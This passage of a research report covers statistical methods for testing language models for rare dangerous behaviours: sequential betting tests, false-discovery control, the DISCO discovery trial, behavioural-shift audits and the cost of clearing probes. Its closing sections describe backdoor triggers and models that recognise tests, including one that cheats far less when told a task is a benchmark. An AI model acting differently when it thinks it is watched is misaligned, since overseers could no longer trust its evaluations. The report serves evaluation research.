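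A tester can also save part of a run by ending it once software predicts how it will turn out. Under a threshold null, this cannot cause false flags if the tester ends only runs that look like misses and counts a hit only when it happens. But it reduces power. Suppose the software ends 90% of misses halfway through, and also ends a fifth of the runs that would have become hits. Runs of harmless probes are then about 45% shorter on average. A real problem with a 10% hit rate has a recorded rate of only 8%, and the betting screen fails to flag about 11% of such problems instead of 5%. Agent runs may also be difficult to predict early, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs diverge early.

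### Comparing the methods

| Method | Result | Error under control | Main assumptions | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit method of Jamieson and Jain | List of flags | FDR, with a stricter BH level | Independent hypotheses | At least about two-thirds of the samples that equal allocation needs, in simulations |
| e-PS | List of flags | FDR | Bets that are fair given all earlier results | More real effects found than equal allocation for the same budget |
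| optstop | Average score for each group | None across groups; the rule targets the interval's width | A suitable hierarchical model and a random order of prompts | 57% to 97% of 2,000 planned runs |
| *CELEUS* | Average score for a pool | Chance that the interval ever excludes the true average | Known selection probabilities and a fixed score for each answer | 54% to 62% of the grades that competing methods need |

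The savings are measured against different baselines and in different units, so the method with the largest percentage isn't necessarily the best. A developer who wants a list of dangerous behaviours needs one of the first two methods or the betting screen. The other two suit a developer who wants to know how well a model performs overall.

### Why a stable ranking says little about rare dangers

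Papers on cheaper evaluation often check that the shortened test ranks models in the same order as the full one. Pilditch ran this check on one model with its answers limited to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. The order stayed the same, but average scores at neighbouring limits were about 0.3 apart, so even an error of 0.1 in every score would not have changed the order.

Rare behaviours have almost no effect on a ranking. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on 1,000 prompts, and five of the prompts test for a dangerous behaviour. Removing those five prompts changes each score by at most about half a percentage point, so the ranking stays the same, but the shortened test no longer tests for the dangerous behaviour.

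Choosing prompts by how well they help rank models can make this worse. A prompt that every earlier model handled safely doesn't help rank those models, so this method will tend to drop it. If a new model is the first to respond unsafely to that prompt, the shortened test will miss the failure.

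## What happened when these methods were tried on generative models?

In the closest published trial found so far, Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one model to search for behaviour patterns in another, and used e-BH to limit the share of false findings. An earlier trial, from 2025, used an anytime-valid test to check whether a model's behaviour had changed. Neither trial tested for dangerous capabilities or backdoors.

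### One model investigates another

In the DeepMind trial, a discovery agent (a language model with statistical tools) receives a topic and a budget of queries to a target model, and must return a list of patterns in the target's behaviour. A pattern is a claim about how often something happens under stated conditions, so one striking output is not enough to establish one. Each hypothesis corresponds to a probe and each query to a run, but the agent invents the probes as it goes.

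| Task | What the agent looks for | Total queries | Queries per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe length | Dishes whose recipes are longer in French than in English, or the reverse | 900 | 30 |
| Hedging | Topics on which the model answers without hedging words | 600 | 20 |
| Cats | Prompts that produce unusually many cats of one colour | 400 | 20 |
| Handedness | Prompts that produce unusually many right-handed people | 400 | 20 |
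| Symmetry | Patterns that the model mirrors correctly more or less than 90% of the time | 400 | 50 |

Most of the agents and targets were Gemini models. One confirmed pattern was that prompts for a gentle or patient cat produce more orange cats than prompts for an aggressive one.

### Searching without a statistical test

Madras and colleagues first tried five existing search methods. The simplest is to ask the target to describe its own behaviour. Others spread their queries over a fixed list of categories, or let an agent choose new queries after reading earlier answers. None uses a statistical test to decide what to report.

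These methods had the average FDRs of about 40% to 95% mentioned earlier. For individual combinations of method and task, the FDR ranged from 8% to 100%. Asking the target about itself worked worst, with an FDR of 93% on the text tasks. In one case, this method produced the claim that an image model mirrors complicated patterns correctly less than 90% of the time, but the model succeeded on 99 out of 100 new patterns.

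Madras and colleagues next held back half of each method's queries for fresh tests and applied e-BH with a 10% target. This brought the average FDRs close to or below the target, but reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. Some of that loss presumably came from the smaller search budget rather than from e-BH.

A few combinations stayed well above 10%. The highest was 29%, for self-reports about handedness. The paper suggests that some hypotheses were too vague to verify. An agent can test a vague claim one way during the search and another way afterwards, and e-BH doesn't guarantee that the two tests will agree.

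### How DISCO works

DISCO, the paper's own method, searches and tests at the same time. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent chooses a hypothesis, which can be new or one it has already tested.
2. If the hypothesis is new, the agent fixes the null hypothesis and the statistical test before writing any queries.
3. The agent runs a batch of new queries and calculates a p-value, p.
4. It converts p into an e-value, κp^(κ−1), and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result. The tester chooses κ, a number between 0 and 1, in advance.
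5. It freezes the hypothesis, so that it gets no more queries, if the running e-value has reached 50 or the hypothesis has had three batches. It also drops the hypothesis if the running e-value is below 0.99.

When the budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH to all the hypotheses it has tested.

With κ = 0.5, for example, the e-value is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and three such batches multiply to 125. If the p-value is 0.5, the e-value is 0.71 and the agent drops the hypothesis. If a harmless hypothesis has p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, its e-value averages 1, and the agent has about a 74% chance of dropping it after one batch. This rule, called a futility stop, limits the testing done on most harmless hypotheses.

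The conversion works with almost any ordinary test, including comparisons of two proportions or two averages, but for a simple threshold probe it gives weaker evidence than a direct likelihood-ratio bet. Suppose the 1% probe from earlier sections produces three hits in a batch of 30. The p-value is 0.0033, which converts to an e-value of 8.7, or about 14 on average with the randomised p-values that DISCO uses. The likelihood-ratio bet on a 10% hit rate would give 76. If the true rate is 10%, reaching an e-value of 200 would typically take two or three batches (60 to 90 runs) with DISCO's conversion, compared with about 40 runs with the direct bet.

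### Counting only the hypotheses tested

For a given number of flags, the e-value that e-BH requires for each flag is proportional to K, the number of hypotheses. An agent with 900 queries in batches of 30 could test up to 30 hypotheses. If it returns to promising ones and tests only 15, using K = 15 instead of 30 would halve the e-value needed for a flag.

However, the standard proof for e-BH requires the tester to fix K in advance. Suppose every hypothesis is harmless and the target is 10%. The first hypothesis gets an e-value of 10 with 10% probability and 0 otherwise. If it gets 10, the agent stops and flags it, since 10 is enough when K is 1. Otherwise the agent tests a second hypothesis, which gets an e-value of 20 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise. An e-value of 20 is enough for a flag when K is 2. Both e-values are valid because they average 1, but the chance of a false flag is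 10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5%.

DISCO avoids this by hiding the exact e-values and the target's outputs from the part of the agent that chooses hypotheses. In the simplest version, that part is told only whether each running e-value has reached 50. E-values of 0 and 10 then look the same, so the agent cannot stop because it got a 10. The number of hypotheses it tests can therefore depend on whether e-values have reached 50, but not on their exact values.

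The paper proves that, if the final step uses the number of hypotheses actually tested,

FDR ≤ α × A + M × P.

Here M is the largest number of hypotheses the agent could test, and P is the chance that a harmless hypothesis ever reaches the freezing threshold. A is the average e-value of harmless hypotheses that have not reached the threshold, measured after the number of batches that makes this average highest. The second term covers searches in which a harmless hypothesis does reach the threshold. For these searches, the proof assumes the worst case, that every flag is false.

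The tester estimates A and P by simulation. With κ = 0.2, a threshold of 50, at most three batches per hypothesis and at most 30 hypotheses, A is 0.75 and P is 0.0026. For a 5% target, the bound is 0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026, or about 12%. A refinement that accounts for the limited number of batches lowers the bound to 6.8%. With κ = 0.5 and a threshold of 200, the bound is 5.2% without the refinement. The tester can also run e-BH at a stricter level to bring the bound down to the target.

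In the trial, Madras and colleagues used a version of the bound that they calculated after each search. It limits the FDR to 10% if no harmless hypothesis reached the threshold. The chance that one did was at most about 3% on average, so the proven limit without this condition is about 13%.

The second term grows with the number of hypotheses, which is a problem for large screens. With 1,000 hypotheses and a threshold of 50, M × P is 2.6, so the bound is useless. By Ville's inequality, a threshold of 100,000 would limit the term to one percentage point, but the agent would use more queries on patterns it had already established. An e-value of 50 is also too low for e-BH at that scale unless there are at least 200 flags.

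A developer with a fixed list of 1,000 probes doesn't need DISCO's hidden bins. K is 1,000 from the start, so ordinary e-BH works and the tester can look at the exact evidence. The bins are useful when an agent generates hypotheses during the search and nobody knows how many there will be.

### What the proof assumes

To calculate A and P, the tester must know how p-values are distributed for harmless hypotheses. Hits come in whole numbers, so ordinary p-values are not spread evenly between 0 and 1. DISCO adds a random adjustment that spreads them evenly when the true rate is exactly at the limit. If the rate is lower, the p-values tend to be larger and their distribution is unknown. For such cases, the paper gives a simpler bound of α + M/(freezing threshold), where M is the number of hypotheses. With 30 hypotheses and a threshold of 50, the second term adds 60 percentage points to α, so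 the bound is informative only with a much higher threshold.

The proof also assumes memoryless sampling, meaning that once the query is known, the output does not depend on previous rounds. This is essentially the earlier condition for stopping an e-BH screen safely. A fixed model satisfies it if each query starts a new conversation.

### What DISCO found

No complete list of a model's real behaviours exists, so Madras and colleagues estimated the FDR by testing each reported pattern again on 100 new queries. They counted a pattern as a true discovery if its new p-value was at most 0.05. A real but weak pattern could fail this test, so their main estimate of the FDR used a different calculation. The p-values of false patterns should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should be above 0.5. Doubling the number of patterns with p-values above 0.5 therefore gives an estimate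 of how many are false. If three out of ten reported patterns have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is that six are false.

The table shows averages per search. "e-BH with a fixed count" searches in batches, as DISCO does, but sets K in advance to the largest number of hypotheses it could test. "Flag at 10" reports a pattern as soon as its e-value reaches 10, without correcting for multiple tests.

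| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no test | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| e-BH with a fixed count | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Flag at 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

On the text tasks, DISCO and the investigator agent without a test each reported about 7.5 patterns per search. About 7.1 of DISCO's were true discoveries, compared with 4.0 of the investigator's. DISCO also made over 60% more true discoveries than e-BH with a fixed count.

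DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was far below the 10% target, and stricter targets only slightly reduced the number of true discoveries. With a target of 2.5%, it made 92% as many true discoveries as at 10% on the text tasks and 96% as many on the image tasks, probably because most of the patterns it found were strong.

The symmetry task was an exception. DISCO made only about one true discovery per search, slightly fewer than the investigator agent with e-BH and about half as many as the investigator without a test. The budget allowed only eight batches of 50.

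The good results of "flag at 10" are misleading for safety testing. This rule has no FDR guarantee, and it probably did well because the agents mostly proposed true hypotheses. In a separate simulation where real effects were sparse, its FDR exceeded the target while DISCO's stayed below it. A safety screen with 950 harmless probes out of 1,000 is more like the simulation, and the rule could falsely flag up to 95 of the harmless probes on average.

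The re-tests have a weakness too, because the discovery model that ran the search also wrote the new queries and created the automatic graders. If a grader makes the same mistake both times, a false pattern will appear to hold up. The paper acknowledges that some patterns may hold only for the kinds of prompts this model writes.

Every method had the same total budget, so the trial measured how many patterns each could find, not how many queries early stopping saved. DISCO used about 30 queries per true discovery on the handedness task, between 117 and 291 on the recipe tasks, and 381 on the symmetry task. These patterns involve common behaviour, such as the colour of cats, and rare behaviour would take far more queries to find.

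### Has a model's behaviour changed?

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) tested one hypothesis at a time. A developer might check whether fine-tuning a model for one task has made it more toxic, or a regulator might check whether a company still offers the approved model.

The tester gives each prompt to both the old and the new model, and a grader scores each output between 0 and 1. A small neural network, trained on earlier batches, converts each score s into a number f(s) between −0.5 and 0.5. The tester then multiplies the wealth by

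1 + f(old score) − f(new score).

If the two models have the same distribution of scores, f has the same average for both, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. If the new model is more toxic, the network can learn to give high numbers to mild outputs and low numbers to toxic ones. For example, if it gives 0.2 to a mild output and −0.2 to a toxic one, a prompt that gets a mild output from the old model and a toxic one from the new model multiplies the wealth by 1.4. When the wealth reaches 20, the tester concludes that the behaviour has changed.

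The network compares whole distributions, so it can detect a change that leaves the average score the same. For example, a model might become slightly milder on most prompts and much worse on a few.

For their main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. They compared every version with the original on prompts that tend to bring out toxic text. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed versions of Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of repetitions. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more, usually a few hundred.

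To measure false positives, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. They repeated this 24 times for each of the three models, and the test gave one false alarm in 72 runs. An ordinary test for differences between distributions, repeated after every batch, gave four. These counts are too small to establish an error rate on their own, but they are consistent with the guarantee from Ville's inequality.

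### Allowing small changes

Almost any update changes a model slightly, so Richter and colleagues added a tolerance, ε. The null hypothesis is then that the two distributions differ by at most ε, measured as the largest average advantage any allowed network could achieve. Dividing each factor by e^ε keeps the bet fair, because the factor averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε.

One experiment applied this to translation between English and Spanish or French. The tolerance was the change in Llama 3 8B's scores when a few examples were added to the prompt. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya 23 8B, a much better translator, and detected a difference beyond the tolerance in nearly all of 32 repetitions after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models, adding examples improved Llama's translations almost to Aya's level, so the tolerance was much wider. The test found no difference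 beyond it in ten repetitions of up to 600 prompts.

The distance is hard to measure. For two of the fine-tuned models, the estimate was still rising as the network got more training data when the data ran out. If a tester underestimates the distance, a change can seem to be within the tolerance when it is not. This may explain why one model that seemed to be within the tolerance set off the test in three of 24 repetitions at two of the settings. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since a test with a 5% error rate gives at least three false alarms in 24 repetitions about 12% of the time.

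Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find backdoors, because ordinary prompts may never contain the trigger. For several behaviours with separate tolerances, they suggest running parallel tests and dividing the allowed error among them. With 1,000 behaviours, each test would need a wealth of 20,000, which takes about 3.3 times as many prompts as a wealth of 20 if the logarithm of wealth grows steadily. They did not try applying e-BH to the same bets, which would require a wealth of only 200 if it flagged 50 behaviours at an FDR target of 10%.

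### Which combination is still untested?

Several other studies use parts of the same approach. *SLICE* (2026) uses a sequential test to detect whether a company secretly answers some queries with a cheaper model. The test asks for random numbers, because models differ in which numbers they give most often, so a single reply can be strong evidence of which model answered. The replies in the experiment were real, but the switching between models was simulated. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), one model reads about 20 pairs of responses from two others, proposes a difference between them, and checks it in a blinded test on new prompts. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) bet on two opposed null hypotheses at once, an idea the next section explains.

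The table compares the two main trials with the earlier watermark experiment, which used e-value posterior sampling.

| Trial | Hypotheses tested together | FDR control | New model runs | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | At most 30 | e-BH | Yes | Recipes, hedging and images |
| Behavioural shift | One | Not needed | Yes | Toxicity and translation |
| Watermarks | 500 | e-BH | No, the texts already existed | Signs of a watermark |

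These trials are good evidence that betting tests and e-BH can keep false findings low on real model outputs. They are much weaker evidence about how many model runs these methods save, because none of them measured the savings in a large screen compared with a well-chosen fixed design. All of them used e-values, and no trial found so far applies BH to anytime-valid p-values from a language model's behaviour, or screens hundreds of rare dangerous behaviours with new runs for each.

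A useful next trial would plant dangerous behaviours in a model at known rates and mix the probes for them with many harmless probes. The testers would then know which flags were false, without estimating this from re-tests, and could count the dangerous behaviours that the screen missed.

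## What does a screen say about the probes it did not flag?

A screen that flags nothing has an FDR of zero, however dangerous the model is. Controlling the FDR limits the share of flags that are false, but not the number of real problems among the unflagged probes. A developer who wants to treat an unflagged probe as evidence of safety has to test for safety directly.

### What 32 clean runs rule out

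In the screen that bets on a 10% hit rate against a 1% limit, a probe with no hits reaches its futility stop at run 32. A model with a 9% hit rate has a 4.9% chance of producing no hits in 32 runs, so at 95% confidence this result excludes only hit rates above about 9%. The chance is 19% for a model with a 5% hit rate and 52% for one with a 2% rate. The tester dropped the probe because it was unlikely to earn a flag, which doesn't show that the hit rate is below 1%.

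The false nondiscovery rate (FNR) is the expected share of real problems among the probes a screen does not flag. Genovese and Wasserman gave it this name, according to *False discovery and false nondiscovery rates in single-step multiple testing procedures* (2006). In the earlier screen of 1,000 probes, 50 were real problems with a 10% hit rate, and the screen missed about two of them, so the FNR is about 0.25%. If those 50 had a 2% hit rate, the screen would miss nearly all of them, but the FNR would still be just under 5%. A tester who cleared all 1,000 probes without running the model would have an FNR of 5%. When most probes are harmless, a low FNR is weak evidence that a screen works.

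The sequential version of BH by Bartroff and Song controls both the FDR and the FNR. The tester has to specify an alternative hypothesis, such as a hit rate of at least 10%, as well as the null. The tester can drop m probes once each has a wealth below about mβ/M, where M is the number of probes and β is the FNR target. With β = 5%, most of the harmless probes would stop at about run 36 instead of run 32. If the real problems are independent, the FNR is at most β times their share of all probes. The guarantee doesn't cover hit rates between 1% and 10%, which belong to neither hypothesis. It may also be impossible to achieve if each probe has a maximum number of runs. For that case, Bartroff and Song offer a version that controls only the FDR.

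### Reversing the null hypothesis

To show that a model is safe, the tester can reverse the null hypothesis, as Feng and colleagues do, and try to reject the claim that the hit rate is at least r. If the hit rate is exactly r, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, and any higher rate makes it smaller. The tester can reject the null hypothesis at 95% confidence once this chance is 5% or less, which requires

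n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r).

For small r, this is roughly 3/r. The table uses the average price of $1.84 a run from earlier sections.

| Hit rate to exclude | Clean runs per probe | Cost per probe | Cost of 1,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $53 | $53,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $550 | $550,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $5,500 | $5.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $55,000 | $55 million |

Checking after every run requires no extra runs here. For r = 1%, the tester can multiply the wealth by 1/0.99 after each miss and by 0 after a hit. This bet is fair at a 1% hit rate and loses wealth on average at higher rates. The wealth reaches 20 after 299 clean runs, the same number as in the fixed design.

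One hit permanently reduces the wealth from this bet to zero, and even a model with a hit rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of a hit in 299 runs. A bet that can recover from a hit multiplies the wealth by 0.999/0.99 after a miss and by 0.1 after a hit. It needs 332 clean runs, or 587 runs if one of them is a hit.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares such numbers with the sizes of eight public test suites. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, which is enough to exclude a 1% harm rate. But a model with a 0.1% rate would still produce a clean record 59% of the time. The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 prompts, too few to exclude a 0.1% rate.

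These calculations assume independent runs. For the earlier model that always misbehaves on 1% of prompts, the chance of 300 clean runs is 5% with 300 different prompts, but 74% with 30 prompts run ten times each. Prompts written from a shared template cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Kaur estimates that with ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the prompts provide about as much information as half as many independent ones.

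### Clearing many probes at once

The tester can apply BH or e-BH to the reversed null hypotheses. A false discovery is then a cleared probe whose hit rate is at least r, and the FDR is the expected share of such probes on the cleared list. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) uses the same idea for single outputs, controlling the FDR among the outputs it selects as reliable.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 probes never produce a hit. For an FDR of 5% on the cleared list, the BH limit is 950 × 5%/1,000 = 0.0475. Each probe then needs 304 clean runs, only five more than without the correction, because so many probes pass. But clearing all 950 takes about 289,000 runs, nearly seven times as many as the whole betting screen used. A probe that the betting screen drops after 32 clean runs has a wealth of only 1.4 in the safety bet, and it needs about 21 to be cleared.

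A 5% FDR could also be too loose for severe harms, because it allows an average of up to 47 dangerous probes on a cleared list of 950. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the list contains no probe with a hit rate of 1% or more needs 986 clean runs of each probe.

Many probes will end up on neither list. In the earlier screen, the harmless probes had hit rates exactly at the 1% limit, so a test that clears a probe only when it rules out a 1% hit rate should almost never clear them. The developer can report such probes as unresolved or clear them at a looser limit.

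### How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?

Conventional levels such as 5% take no account of what each error costs. Kaur derives the threshold from two numbers, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, L, and the odds of a real problem before testing. The tester should treat the model as safe only if

prior odds × likelihood ratio ≤ 1/L.

In the betting screen, the wealth is the likelihood ratio of a 10% hit rate to a 1% hit rate. If 50 of 1,000 probes have real problems, the prior odds that a probe has one are 50/950, or 1 to 19. A futility stop at a wealth of 0.05 lowers those odds to 1 to 380, so stopping is reasonable only if a miss is at most 380 times as bad as a false alarm.

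| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Drop the probe when wealth falls below | Clean runs before dropping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 66 |

When real problems have a 10% hit rate, each tenfold increase in the weight given to a miss adds only 24 clean runs. Rarer problems require many more. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and starts from even odds. This regulator needs 915 clean prompts to distinguish a 1% harm rate from 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

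The consequences of each kind of error should also determine what happens to unresolved probes. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) describes filters that let a message through only when its estimated probability of being safe is high. A developer could similarly send unresolved probes for severe harms to a human investigator, along with the flagged ones. A 10% FDR target may be too strict for these probes, since a false flag wastes only a few hours of work.

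### A cheap first screen and a closer look

A cheap first screen finds common problems quickly and leaves money for the probes that matter most. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 probes concern severe harms. Running each of them 2,995 times takes about 60,000 runs and costs $110,000, compared with $5.5 million for all 1,000. The clean runs from the first screen count towards the total, because the safety bet stays valid if the tester stops and later resumes.

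Developers already combine broad and deep testing in a similar way. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* describes a growing suite of automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent model updates, and expert-led "deep dives".

The plan fails if the closer look covers only the probes the first screen flagged. A behaviour with a 0.1% hit rate has a 97% chance of producing no hits in 32 runs, yet it would occur about 1,000 times in a million conversations. The developer should therefore choose the probes for severe harms in advance and test them thoroughly whatever the first screen finds.

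Some harms are too rare even for that. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a given harmful behaviour, and study how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The growth is regular enough for them to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. Their forecasts depend on the trend continuing. The clean-run calculation doesn't need that assumption, but it cannot reach such low rates.

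For tasks with several steps, the meaning of a clean record also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. The tester starts the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, it can make at least 169 attempts at individual steps before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress, it can make only 10.

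Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption.

### An audit that can end in a pass

Zhou and colleagues study audits that can find a fault or declare that the system has passed. Their auditor looks for a failure mode, a group of inputs where the system's average score is below a limit q. The group must make up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in their experiments). The auditor repeatedly chooses a group, draws a random input from it and has the system's answer graded.

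The audit tests two null hypotheses on the same data:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system has a fault.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor will have found a failure mode by observation m, and will choose only failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

The auditor tests the model's null by betting on wrong answers. With q = 85% and a suspected accuracy of 65%, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and a correct one by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. The auditor can switch groups at any time, because under the model's null every permitted group has an accuracy of at least 85%, so no choice of group increases the wealth on average.

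The strongest version of the test estimates the accuracy from earlier answers, much as in the 1% probe. It also divides the initial wealth among bets that start at different times, because the auditor may take a while to find the failure mode. A bet that starts after the auditor has found it avoids the earlier losses.

To test the auditor's null, the auditor bets on correct answers, beginning at observation m. Zhou and colleagues prove that starting earlier would be pointless, because until the budget of m observations is used up, the chance of a justified pass can be no higher than the permitted chance of a wrong one. Suppose a test with a 5% error rate could declare a pass before observation m more than 5% of the time. It would do the same in a second audit that is identical up to that point, but in which the auditor switches to a failing group at observation m and stays there. The auditor's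 null is true in the second audit, so this would break the error guarantee.

A fault, by contrast, can show up at any time. The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, so the auditor can test each at the 5% level and have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true one.

### What weak auditors miss

The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions from the GPQA dataset. Zhou and colleagues simulated the system's answers, so they knew the true accuracy for each subject and education level. The limit was 85%. Accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% in the version with the largest fault and 60% to 77% in the version with the smallest. A fourth version had no fault. They repeated each audit 100 times, with m = 40 and at most 250 observations.

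The study compared three kinds of auditor. Some followed a plan fixed in advance, such as sampling equally from all known groups. An adaptive auditor trained small neural networks on the graded answers to predict where the system would fail, without knowing the subjects or levels. An "oracle" knew the failure mode from the start.

The adaptive auditor found faults much more often than the auditors with fixed plans, which frequently passed faulty systems. The oracle did best and sometimes needed only 15 to 25 observations. When the system had no fault, every auditor usually passed it, but the adaptive one took much longer because it kept finding the system's weakest areas.

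The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had checked its output for 81 notes in 28 categories, a total of 2,268 comparisons. Agreement was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Eleven categories fell below the 83% limit, even though the overall average was above it. Zhou and colleagues ran 40 audits with each method, using up to 400 observations per audit. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and only an auditor given the weak categories in advance did better.

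When an auditor with a fixed plan passes a faulty system, no statistical error has occurred. The test correctly rejected the auditor's null hypothesis, which was false because the auditor was never going to settle on the failure mode. Zhou and colleagues warn that people may misread such a pass as proof that the system is robust. They prove that passing implies the absence of failure modes only in the limit of a large budget, and only for an auditor who is certain to find a failure mode eventually if one exists.

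The model's null hypothesis covers only groups that make up at least 5% of inputs, so even a perfect auditor of this kind would reveal little about rare dangers, such as a backdoor trigger that could appear in one input in a billion.

### Behaviour that the prompts do not bring out

Clean runs put an upper bound on the hit rate only for prompts like those tested. A model could behave well on all of them and badly on most user prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. The real queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble the prompts that attackers write.

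Backdoors are the extreme case, because if the trigger is not among the candidate strings, a backdoored model is no more likely to produce a hit than a clean one, and a million runs are no more informative than ten. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and a screen of 10,000 candidates covers less than one in ten billion of them.

The trigger also does not have to be a fixed string. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and another to give slanted political answers only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Their method compares a suspect model's internal activity with that of a matched clean model, and it can give a warning when a prompt is only close to the trigger. For the Harry Potter model, these close prompts scored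 about three standard deviations above ordinary prompts by one measure, compared with 40 for prompts that contained the trigger. This makes the trigger easier to find, but only if some test prompts come near it. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, reasoning that any large collection would probably contain some.

Tests for dangerous capabilities have a similar problem, since a model may fail only because the tester gave it poor instructions or tools. Kaur recommends a positive control, running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. In an illustrative calculation, a testing campaign succeeds 90% of the time with dangerous models and 10% of the time with acceptable ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that elicit no harm, on a benchmark where the harm rate is 0.1% for dangerous models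 and 0.05% for acceptable ones. If the campaign would succeed equally often with both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of safety.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

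Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested. But the paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

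Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they could cheat. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. peralice calls the result very tentative, as it comes from a few days' work on a single task, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier tests.

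Models can also behave worse in evaluations than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how six models, acting as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested.

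Testers cannot simply discard the transcripts in which a model recognises the test, because Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model does not always say when it thinks it is being tested. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked recognition of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

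More runs do not help when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. If a model cheats in 34% of real tasks but only 7% of tests, a long enough screen with a 20% limit will clear it with high confidence. The tester has to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did and as OpenAI is starting to do regularly. Before a model's first release there is little or no real use to examine, so the developer has to rely on tests that resemble real use as closely as possible.
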